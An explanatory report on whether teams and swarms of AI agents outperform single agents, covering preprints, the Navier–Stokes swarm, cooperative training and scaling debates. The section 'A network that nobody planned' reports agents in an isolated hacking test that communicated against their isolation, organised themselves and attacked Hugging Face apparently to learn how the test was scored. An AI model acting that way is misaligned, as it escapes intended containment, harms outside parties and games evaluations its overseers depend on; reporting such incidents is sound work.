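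The audit and Tran and Kiela's paper are both preprints, published without peer review. Another preprint, *At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a team improves more than a single agent when both get the same resources for improvement. The experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and did not retrain it. Instead, a search procedure rewrote the agents' instructions and kept the versions that worked better. The single agent had one set of instructions, while the team had separate instructions for a planner, an executor that chose the actions, and a critic. Both searches could make the same number of calls to the model.

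On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the search raised the single agent's success rate by 9.7 points, to 75.4%. The team reached 76.9%. It solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and failed seven that the single agent solved. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 80% of the time (p = 0.80). The search left the instructions for the team's planner and critic empty, and the critic never changed what the executor did.

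The counts of nine and seven don't prove that the two are equally good, since they are compatible with anything from a team about four points worse to one seven points better. The budgets were equal only during the search. In the final test the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0, so the team failed to gain a clear advantage even with 1.8 times the calls. On a shopping test with 80 tasks, the team scored lower than the single agent, though this difference could also be chance. Dylan and colleagues suggest that a small model playing all three roles isn't capable enough to make the roles different. If so, a stronger model might give a different result.

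### Why agents work badly together

To study what goes wrong inside teams, Pappu, El and colleagues gave teams of four agents exercises that psychologists use with people. In "Lost at Sea", a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a fire on a yacht, and is scored on how far its ranking is from the US Coast Guard's. One agent, the expert, received the official reasoning about every item. The team's rankings had 56% more error than the expert's own, and still had 59% more when the other agents knew who the expert was. Groups of people usually match their expert once they know who it is.

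The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents compromised with the expert instead of deferring to it. In a similar exercise about a crash on the Moon, an expert explained that the crew didn't need a portable heater, because they would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent called these points valid but then proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise. Teams that made more such compromises did worse, and so did larger teams, whose extra members diluted the expert's opinion further. Compromising also protected teams against sabotage, and the result hardly changed when one agent deliberately argued for the worst ranking.

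These exercises used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On ordinary test questions, stronger models were better at using an expert. When told which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat their best member on four of five tests, for example scoring 83% to its 78% on graduate-level science. But the researchers worked out these hints from the models' results, and a real team would have to find its expert itself. Without the hints, the teams scored below their best member on all five tests.

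The other study, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses 652 programming tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. The features are compatible, but they affect overlapping parts of the code, so the agents have to agree on how to make their changes. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other at any time. A program then merges their work and tests both features.

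Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that had to build both features. Across all five models, the drop averaged 30%. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, and raising that limit brought no improvement, so more resources would probably not have closed the gap.

Messages reduced direct conflicts between the two sets of changes, but did not raise the success rate. Agents ignored questions, sent information too late or flooded their partner with status reports. They also broke promises about what they would change and where. In a few successful cases they divided the work sensibly or negotiated a solution, so the models had some of the necessary skills but rarely used them.

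The test is deliberately hard on teams because neither agent sees the other's assignment, while the single agent sees both. A manager who could choose would give both features to one agent, but companies can't always do this, for example when the agents belong to different owners. Both leading models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

### When no agent has all the information

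Teams have a theoretical advantage when each member knows something the others do not. Suppose three agents each see the result of one fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and the team has to say whether the total is odd or even. As with an XOR gate, knowing only some of the inputs does not help, because if even one toss is unknown, the total is equally likely to be odd or even. Thinking longer or voting on their guesses would not help the agents, but they can solve the problem if two of them send their results to the third.

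A single agent that sees all three coins can solve it too. The team therefore has an advantage only when something, such as privacy rules or different owners, prevents any one agent from reading everything. Otherwise, Tran and Kiela's argument applies again.

Agents also have to share what they know, and they often don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with an invented task in which five agents choose among four candidates. All five see four clues that favour the wrong candidate, and each also sees two of six further clues that favour the right one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 200 such tasks:

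| Arrangement | Right choices |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the clues | 92.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate among agents with partial clues | 18.2% |
| Vote over 30 answers based on partial clues | 1.0% |

Communication helped a lot compared with voting, which used nearly as many tokens, but the debate still did worse than guessing. The agents mentioned all their private clues in only 6% of the tasks, so the discussion usually repeated the misleading evidence they all already had. Agents that read messages about a different task did better, at 24.8%, which suggests that the real messages mostly reinforced the wrong choice. A stronger model might share its clues more reliably, but the debate's advantage over voting is not evidence that the agents combined their knowledge well.

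### When one agent has too much to read

Even if one agent can read everything, its accuracy may fall as the text gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), another preprint, turns this into a model that predicts when a team should win. A single agent has an "attention tax", the additional mistakes it makes as its context grows, while a team has a "handoff tax", the handoff loss each time a new agent starts from a summary. The arrangement with the lower total tax should do better.

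Their example is an agent that processes a ledger, a list of financial transactions. The instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. Their measure of the risk at each step is the negative logarithm of the chance of success, chosen because it can be added across steps. Small values are close to the chance of failure, so 0.02 means about 2%.

In the example, the risk at each step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context. Each earlier transaction adds 400 tokens to the context, which raises the risk by 0.002. A fresh agent therefore fails about 1% of the time, an agent at its 22nd transaction about 5%, and an agent at its 100th about 19%. Suppose the team instead uses a fresh agent for every transaction, each starting from a 300-token note. At each handoff, the note's length adds 0.0015 to the risk, and the information it leaves out adds 0.02.

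At transaction t, the single agent has t − 1 earlier transactions in its context but no note. Its extra risk compared with a fresh agent is therefore 0.002(t − 1) − 0.0015. For a ledger with L transactions, this extra risk averages 0.001L − 0.0015 from the second transaction onwards. The team does better when the average is more than 0.02, so L must be greater than 21.5. One agent is therefore better for ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a team is better for longer ones.

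Replacing the agent after every transaction is too frequent, though. For long ledgers, the best interval in this example is about 4.5 transactions (the square root of 2 × 0.02 / 0.002). If accuracy did not fall as the context grew, handoffs would only add risk, and one agent would always do at least as well. Tran and Kiela's argument covers this case.

Anchan and Sen then measured the two costs with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Their ledgers included transactions that referred to earlier ones only by number, so an agent had to find the amount in its context or in the note. Working alone, the model failed on 2.7% of transactions when its context was shorter than 2,000 tokens, and on 71% when it was longer than 36,000. From these measurements and the measured cost of a handoff, they predicted that a team with a new agent every five transactions would start to win at 10 transactions.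 They ran both arrangements on 100 ledgers of each length:

| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Team: predicted | Team: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

A run counted as successful if every note passed on the balance unchanged and the agents got every transaction right, not counting percentage fees. The researchers excluded these fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. The team also reached the right final balance more often at all three lengths, for example on 64 ledgers against 49 at 20 transactions.

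The predictions were good, but all three lengths were beyond the crossover, so they did not test the crossover itself. The measurements are compatible with a crossover anywhere between about 6 and 27 transactions. Anchan and Sen also decided how to analyse the data only after all the runs were complete, and they tested only one model, at its lowest reasoning setting.

Whether the resources were equal depends on what one counts. Both arrangements had the same limit for each transaction, but the team's notes did not count toward it. At 20 transactions, the team produced twice as many tokens as the single agent. At 100, the two produced about the same number, but the single agent read ten times as much as the team because it reread its growing history at every step. On the longest ledgers, the team did better and used fewer tokens in total.

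The advantage may not require several agents. Every member of the team was the same model, and a single agent that regularly wrote itself a note and cleared its context would do almost the same thing. Anchan and Sen similarly call the second agent "incidental" in tasks with several independent branches. One agent can also benefit from managing its context, as OpenAI found on ARC-AGI-3, where a model did far better after its harness began to summarise its history.

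The kind of damage a long context does also varies. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text into the context of arithmetic problems. The model's arithmetic did not get noticeably worse, but at the greatest length the model left out the required answer line in about a quarter of its replies, though nearly all of these still contained the right number. A team could avoid such failures only because each new agent gets the instructions again, and repeating the instructions to a single agent might work as well.

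### When an expert divides the work

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is mostly critical of teams, but it reports the largest gain for a team in this debate. In a task built for the study, a system has to follow several investors' transactions through long tables of prices. GPT-5 got 57.0% right with voting over several runs and 96.5% with a division of labour designed by an expert.

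In the design Anchan and Sen describe, one agent extracts the relevant data for each investor and another does the calculations, while an ordinary program controls the order of the steps. Each agent therefore reads only what it needs. The team cost $555 to run, 16% more than the vote at $478, so the extra spending is unlikely to explain a gain of almost 40 points.

A good plan didn't help every model equally, because dividing a task helps only if the agents can do the parts. GPT-OSS, an open model, improved from 26.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o stayed at about 22% because it kept making mistakes in retrieving data and calculating, whichever agent did the work.

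Jwalapuram and colleagues also tested frameworks that design teams automatically. These produced only three clear improvements on the task, of 4.3 to 6.6 points, using roughly two to five times the resources of voting. In practice, many of the frameworks had several agents attempt the same problem instead of dividing it. The successful division depended on a person who understood the task's structure, just as MAKER depended on a step-by-step strategy that people gave it.

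Even the gain of 39.5 points doesn't isolate the value of having a team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the team and the vote did not have the same tools. They also differed in the expert's plan and in how much text each call handled. A fairer test would give a single GPT-5 agent the same tools and plan, and clear its context after each investor.

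## What have networks of hundreds or thousands of agents achieved?

The controlled comparisons of teams and single agents mostly involved three to five agents. In 2026, AI companies and researchers ran networks of hundreds or thousands of agents, often on much harder tasks. Few of these companies and researchers repeated the task with a smaller network, so the results show what a large network can do but rarely how much its size contributed.

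### Ten thousand agents on one mathematical problem

The largest reported success concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that it can. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and spins faster and faster, while the total energy stays finite.

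OpenAI used an unreleased model, still in training, that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, its researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents solved a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers then concentrated on Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

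The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, or roughly one message per 48,000 tokens, so most of the text was probably the agents' own work rather than conversation. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

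GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write a version of the proof in Lean that a computer can check, and OpenAI published both versions. A successful check makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the Clay Institute's problem. In September, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

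OpenAI's researchers steered the search throughout. They asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. After the Euler result, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas for new prompts. The successful group received this kind of guidance. People therefore did part of the orchestrator's work, including deciding which problem should get the most resources.

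The success seems to have been unexpected. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." His recollection is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand. The researchers had also set out to test this ability, so they had already thought of it.

### How much did the number of agents matter?

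Brown has said he has no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI has not tried because such runs are expensive. He gave most of the credit to the new model and said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

Comparing the network with one agent given equal resources would be impractical, because one agent writing at the same speed would need about 100 years to produce as much text as 10,000 agents produce in 88 hours. A more practical control would be 10,000 agents that cannot exchange messages, with the run counted as a success if any of them finds a proof. This would show whether communication helped or only the number of attempts mattered. OpenAI's account includes no such control.

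The closest comparison with a smaller effort is the work of two mathematicians outside OpenAI, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent nearly a year on related problems with the help of Codex and Anthropic's Claude. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster released drafts on three of these problems, totaling about 245 pages. The pair had shown that a flow obeying the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. They had not solved the full Navier–Stokes problem, but they had come close without using thousands of agents.

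Their work also raises the question of where the network's ideas came from. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that Buckmaster said OpenAI had used the same broad approach as the pair, which "almost nobody" else was working on. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, and that the proofs differ significantly. It concedes that its models may have benefited from records of the pair's work with Codex, stripped of identifying details, though it thinks this unlikely.

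### Training agents to cooperate

In most of the systems described so far, designers connected models that had learned to work alone, and wrote the roles, the order of turns and the rules for messages. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop relying on elaborate prompts and train agents to cooperate instead. The management scholar Ethan Mollick had expected people to keep designing these organisations for some time. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he admits that he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work.

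According to Brown, OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another, and encourages them to reach goals together. He called such cooperation "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and incoming messages disrupted their work. Brown attributes the improvement mainly to models becoming more general and powerful, and has not explained what else OpenAI changed.

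Training models to cooperate changes the models as well as the connections between them. When designers connect models that are already trained, they can measure each one beforehand and attribute any improvement to the arrangement or the extra computation. But models trained together also learn habits, such as reporting a finding early or leaving a task that another agent has claimed. Part of the network's ability is then stored inside its members, though it may not help a member working alone. A fair baseline is therefore a model given the same amount of training to work alone.

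Some systems train only one part. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5, in which an orchestrator learns to create sub-agents and assign them work, while the sub-agents do not change. Moonshot emphasised shorter waiting times as one of its main results.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained whole teams and included the necessary baselines. Each team consists of copies of one small model, with no leader, roles or turn order. Every agent works on its own copy of the task and decides when to send messages and when to read them. After each attempt, all members get the same reward:

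R = S × (1 − 0.25u)

S is 1 if at least one agent gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the share of its token allowance the team used. A team that succeeds with half its allowance gets 0.875, and one that succeeds with all of it gets 0.75. A team that fails gets 0, however few tokens it used.

Eight separate teams attempt each problem. Training makes the text from teams with above-average rewards more likely and the text from the others less likely. The text includes agents' messages to each other, so an agent can learn to pass on useful information even when a teammate gives the final answer.

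In one task, each agent receives a private number and the team must return the full list in order. As with the coin tosses, no agent can do this alone, so any success exceeds the union baseline. The difficulty is exchanging the numbers reliably. Suppose each transfer works 95% of the time. In a team of four, an agent collects all three of the other numbers 86% of the time (0.95³). In a team of 16, it collects all 15 of the others only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

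Teams of four with the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list, the success rate was 13%, because sending a number helps only the other agents. Many of these agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers and never sent their own. Teams that learned by imitating successful attempts succeeded 35% of the time.

Early in the shared-reward training, about half the teams had a member that never sent its number. By the end, about 80% of teams had settled on one broadcast from each agent. Although all the training used four agents, teams trained this way also beat the other versions with eight and twelve agents. All versions struggled with sixteen.

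The other task is a maze with 391 rooms, in which any agent could find the exit alone. Jha and colleagues compared teams of communicating agents with groups of the same size whose agents had trained alone, and gave every agent the same token allowance. A group succeeded if any member found the exit. With six agents, the communicating team's success rate was about seven percentage points higher. With four, its lead was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the largest groups both methods nearly always succeeded, so communication mainly reduced the number of agents needed.

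The agents used messages to divide the search. Every agent sees a room's three doors in the same order, and agents with similar habits try the same door first. Teams without messages did much worse when the exit was behind the third door, but teams that could send messages did about equally well whichever door it was behind.

People still influenced how the teams organised themselves, by suggesting useful kinds of messages in the prompt and by first training the maze agents on demonstrations. Without these demonstrations, four communicating agents had no clear advantage over four solo agents. The experiment covered only two tasks, with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and one training run for each version. It is good evidence that agents can learn to cooperate, but weak evidence about what a group of 10,000 much larger models would gain from cooperating.

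### A network that nobody planned

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them managed to communicate, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators think the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored.

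A division of labour developed within days. One agent became a coordinator, looked for duplicated work and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for owning, vetoing and stopping tasks. Some risked their own test results to run experiments that would give the other agents information.

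Nobody at OpenAI assigned these roles or intended the network to exist. But the cooperation was not entirely spontaneous. Understanding AI points out that OpenAI had begun training its models to work with other agents. The habit of cooperating, which developers wanted in other settings, may have helped this unwanted network form. Testing one agent at a time could easily miss this effect.

METR reports that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. It judged this from records of the incident, since nobody repeated the test with isolated agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, too much text to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could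 remove confidential details before publication. METR states that these removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### A research society and a Minecraft colony

Other large networks had more open-ended goals, and their results were less impressive. Times Higher Education describes a preprint by more than 40 researchers who studied 936 agents over 12 weeks. People chose broad themes, mostly in AI research, and the agents chose the hypotheses, methods and analyses. Each agent typically led one study from literature review to publication, and together they produced 936 studies.

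In a blind comparison with recent preprints by humans, the agents' papers scored higher for experimental rigour, clarity and how well their claims matched their evidence, but lower for novelty and significance. Of the human papers, 89% introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small open models and minor variations on existing tests.

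The researchers found that interaction alone did not ensure rigour. When evaluation relied only on a paper's text, agents often exaggerated negative results and overlooked mistakes in their code. Running the code and checking the data caught errors that AI reviewers had missed in the text. This fits results from smaller systems, where a good checker often helped more than discussion.

The figures of 20% and 89% compare agents with people, so they do not show whether membership of a society made the agents more or less original. The same model might have introduced new concepts just as rarely without any colleagues. The agents also had very little contact, as these rough averages show:

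| Network | Agents | Duration | Messages | Messages per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 2.7 million | about 70 |
| Hugging Face incident | about 1,200 | about 5 days | over 70,000, including files | about 12 |
| Research society | 936 | 12 weeks | 9,500 | about 0.1 |

The agents in the research society averaged roughly ten messages each in three months, so they worked more like separate researchers than like a team on one problem.

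More contact does not guarantee success either. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs put 50 agents, apparently all running GPT-6.1 Sol, into the building game Minecraft and gave them three hours to create a thriving civilisation. Zombies killed many agents on the first night. The agents lost little by dying, but the colony abandoned many of its ambitious projects. It survived but became bureaucratic. For example, four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

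The researchers also ran contests between teams of agents from different companies. In a strategy game, GPT teams beat Claude teams by six games to one. The researchers thought the GPT teams behaved more like a hive, whereas the Claude teams had a leader and voted on decisions. But the teams used different models, so the result could be due to the models, their organisation, or both. There is also no result for a colony of five agents, which might have wasted less time on appointments or achieved even less.

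Even a much larger number of agents may not outperform a single model. Tech Jacks Solutions' *2 Million AI Agents, No Collective Intelligence* summarises a test called Superminds on MoltBook, a society of reportedly 2 million agents, which did no better on complex reasoning tasks than one leading model. This report is brief and secondhand, so it deserves less weight than the other cases.

Agents can judge their progress more easily on the mathematical problem than on the Minecraft task, and this difference may matter more than the number of agents. A proof is right or wrong, and agents can check a lemma, a smaller result on the way to the main one, before others rely on it. In the Minecraft task, an agent can't easily tell whether a new committee is progress, because a "thriving civilisation" has no agreed definition.

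### More speed or more ability?

A large network can finish work sooner without being able to solve anything a small one could not. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents helps much more with speed than with solving harder problems. Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, is mainly responding to forecasts that millions of AI researchers working in parallel will rapidly increase AI's abilities.

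His argument depends on how quickly the benefit of each additional agent declines. With linear returns, twice as many agents produce twice as much. With power-law returns, output grows as the number of agents raised to some power below 1. If that power is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents, and if it is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. If ten agents score five points more than one agent, 100 score ten points more than one, and a billion score only 45 points more. Returns can also be weaker than logarithmic, with each tenfold increase adding less than the last until the score stops rising.

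Naam concludes that the clearest evidence suggests that larger teams make logarithmic gains at best on hard problems. Forecasters have assumed much larger gains. In an illustrative model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. If that held for a hundredfold increase in labour, software would improve roughly 570 times as fast.

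Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support part of Naam's case. Understanding AI reports that the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, with much smaller gains beyond that. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents sped up the work without improving the final result.

Naam also cites OpenAI's figures on its own research, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew by only 60%. This shows that more AI activity need not produce much more research, though it does not isolate the effect of running agents in parallel. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change. One of his charts extends the curves to a billion agents, far beyond any experiment, so its exact values are very uncertain.

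Others, including some OpenAI researchers, describe swarms as a new scaling law, meaning a regular relationship between the amount of computing power used and the quality of the result. They cite as a precedent OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, which did much better when it could reason at length before answering. A swarm is another way to use more computing power on a problem, and because each agent has its own context, the group can work with more text than fits in one model's context.

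Diminishing returns are compatible with this view. Naam himself notes that models' scores often rise roughly logarithmically with the computation used to run them, and longer reasoning has still been very useful. The two sides disagree more sharply about whether a large team can do things that a small one could not do even with unlimited time.

Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, that counts against Naam's view. On some tests, teams scored higher than single agents even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and on one task only a team succeeded. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. The paper covers only a few tasks, so it is unclear how widely this applies, and other comparisons with equal resources have often found no advantage for teams.

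Speed also grows more slowly than the number of agents. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, measures this with what economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter, λ. N agents work N^λ times as fast as one, so a λ of 1 would mean that they never get in each other's way. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar to estimates for human teams.

As a rough illustration, suppose the same values applied to 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours. The group would work 100 to 630 times as fast as one agent, so one agent would need between one and about six years. A thousand agents would need 12 to 18 days. The 10,000 agents would use 16 to 100 times as much total agent time as a single agent. The calculation assumes that one agent could eventually find the proof, which is the point the two sides disagree about.

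The two views predict different results if researchers keep the model the same and vary the number of agents:

| Experiment | If agents mainly add speed | If larger swarms add ability |
|---|---|---|
| Give a small team much more time | It catches up with the large team | It still fails some tasks that the large team solves |
| Use ten times as many agents, with no time limit | Little or no improvement | A further, fairly predictable improvement |
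| Repeat the Navier–Stokes work with 100 agents | They find a proof, but later | They may never find one |
| Train the agents to cooperate better | The same problems take less time | Harder problems become solvable |

The Opus 5.5 results match the speed column in the first row, and the task that only a team completed matches the ability column. No experiment at this scale directly tests the other rows. The maze experiment is relevant to the last row, but its result was mostly about efficiency, since large groups of solo agents also found the exit. Training did make the task of combining private numbers solvable, but that task required a group only because no agent had all the information.

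The distinction between speed and ability matters less when a swarm runs experiments on how to improve AI. Its members do not become more capable, but the next model may arrive sooner and be better. Brown does not expect a hundredfold acceleration of AI research soon, but he does not rule out a threefold one. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, this also depends on how quickly better technology raises the limit on useful parallel work. If an experiment takes a month and the next one depends on its result, 10,000 agents have to wait as long as ten.

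## Can a network's abilities be predicted before it is assembled?

A run with 10,000 agents can cost millions of dollars, so developers would like to use tests of a network's parts, or of smaller networks, to forecast what the full network will do. This works only if they can measure something early that changes in a regular way as the network grows.

### Too many combinations to test

A developer with 50 components can form 19,600 groups of three (50 × 49 × 48 / 6) and about 10¹⁵ groups of all sizes (2⁵⁰). Testing every group at one per second would take about 36 million years. These figures count only which components take part, not how they are arranged. Three components that work in sequence can be put in six orders, so the 19,600 groups of three become 117,600 designs. Changing prompts or tools would add more.

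If components affected one another only in pairs, 1,225 tests would be enough for a network of 50, one for each pair. But some abilities depend on three or more parts at once, as in the earlier puzzle about whether the total of three coin tosses is odd or even. Riedl and Rosas note that fully calculating how parts share information about an outcome becomes impractical with six or more parts. Even with an exact list of what each component can do, working out which combinations are unsafe can take a great deal of computation.

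Components also change after release. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* omits Claude Sonnet 3.7 from two of its six tests because Anthropic deprecated the model in February 2026, before those tests could be run. A network that relies on outside models can change even if its owner does nothing, and an earlier forecast of its abilities may then no longer apply.

### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

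Suppose a network must complete 20 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. If its accuracy at each step is p, it succeeds p²⁰ of the time:

| Accuracy per step | Success on 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.90 to 0.99 raises success on the whole task from 12% to 82%. Someone who tested a version with 0.80 accuracy per step on 50 tasks would more often than not see no successes, and might conclude that the network lacked the ability. If they had recorded every step across versions, they would have seen steady progress and could have forecast the later scores.

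AI researchers have had a similar dispute about single models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The jump in three-digit addition that Krakauer and colleagues cite, from 1% to 80%, is an example.

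Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the choice of score creates most of these jumps. According to *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they examined 29 ways of scoring models and found no jump with 25 of them. The other four were very harsh. Under exact-match scoring, for example, a sum that is wrong by one digit gets the same mark as one that is wrong by a billion. The researchers then applied harsh scoring to an image model, a type for which nobody had claimed sudden abilities, and produced a jump there too.

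Schaeffer concluded that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". That follows only if somebody is already tracking the right score, one that rises smoothly as ability improves. Scores that give no partial credit are often the ones that matter in practice. A program with one wrong character may not run, so usefulness can jump even when the underlying progress is gradual.

Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every jump. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a threshold. This happened even with scores that reward partial progress. Riedl and Rosas discuss another abrupt change, called grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to solve new examples long after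 memorising its training examples. They conjecture that the model shifts at that moment from information duplicated across many of its parts to information available only from several parts together.

The 20-step calculation applies directly to networks, because many of them pass work through long chains. Anchan and Sen used it to predict how often agents would finish a whole ledger, based on the failure rates for single transactions.

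The comparison with model size works less well here, because developers can train a series of models from small to large and look for a trend, but a network often gains a component all at once. In the coin-toss puzzle with ten tosses instead of three, an agent that has nine results can still only guess, and even scoring that gives partial credit would show no progress before the tenth arrives.

Even here, once the connections exist, a developer who knows that the answer depends on all ten results can predict the improvement by measuring how reliably messages arrive. If the agent has its own result and each of the other nine arrives with probability r, the agent is right ½ + ½r⁹ of the time. That is 69% when r is 0.90 and 96% when r is 0.99.

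### Predicting scores from 260 experiments

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tries to predict which arrangement of agents will do best on a task. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five architectures:

- a single agent
- an independent team, whose outputs a program joins together without comparing them
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results
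- a decentralised team, whose members debate until they agree
- a hybrid team, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between the other agents

With nine models on four tests and eight on the other two, this gave 260 configurations. The table shows the average score of a single agent on each test, and how much higher or lower the best and worst teams scored relative to it:

| Test | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
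|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

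These are relative changes, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all the teams and tests was −0.3%, but individual results varied widely.

The records of individual runs suggest that the results differ so much because the financial task had more work to divide among agents than the Minecraft task. In the financial test, one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third studied a company's operations. In the Minecraft test, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. Centralised teams gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. These teams used much of their budget on messages about such trivial subtasks.

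The researchers aimed to give teams and single agents equal resources, and they report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for both. But in the paper's technical details, a single agent is limited to 10 iterations, while the three workers in a centralised team can use up to 45 between them (3 agents × 3 iterations × 5 rounds). Some of the gain on financial analysis may therefore come from extra work. The losses in Minecraft are more convincing, since more resources should not make a team worse.

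### Where does adding agents stop helping?

The paper's best-known rule is that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. It comes from an equation fitted to all 260 results, in which the effect of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × b.

Here b is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when b is 0.17, or a score of about 45%. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%.

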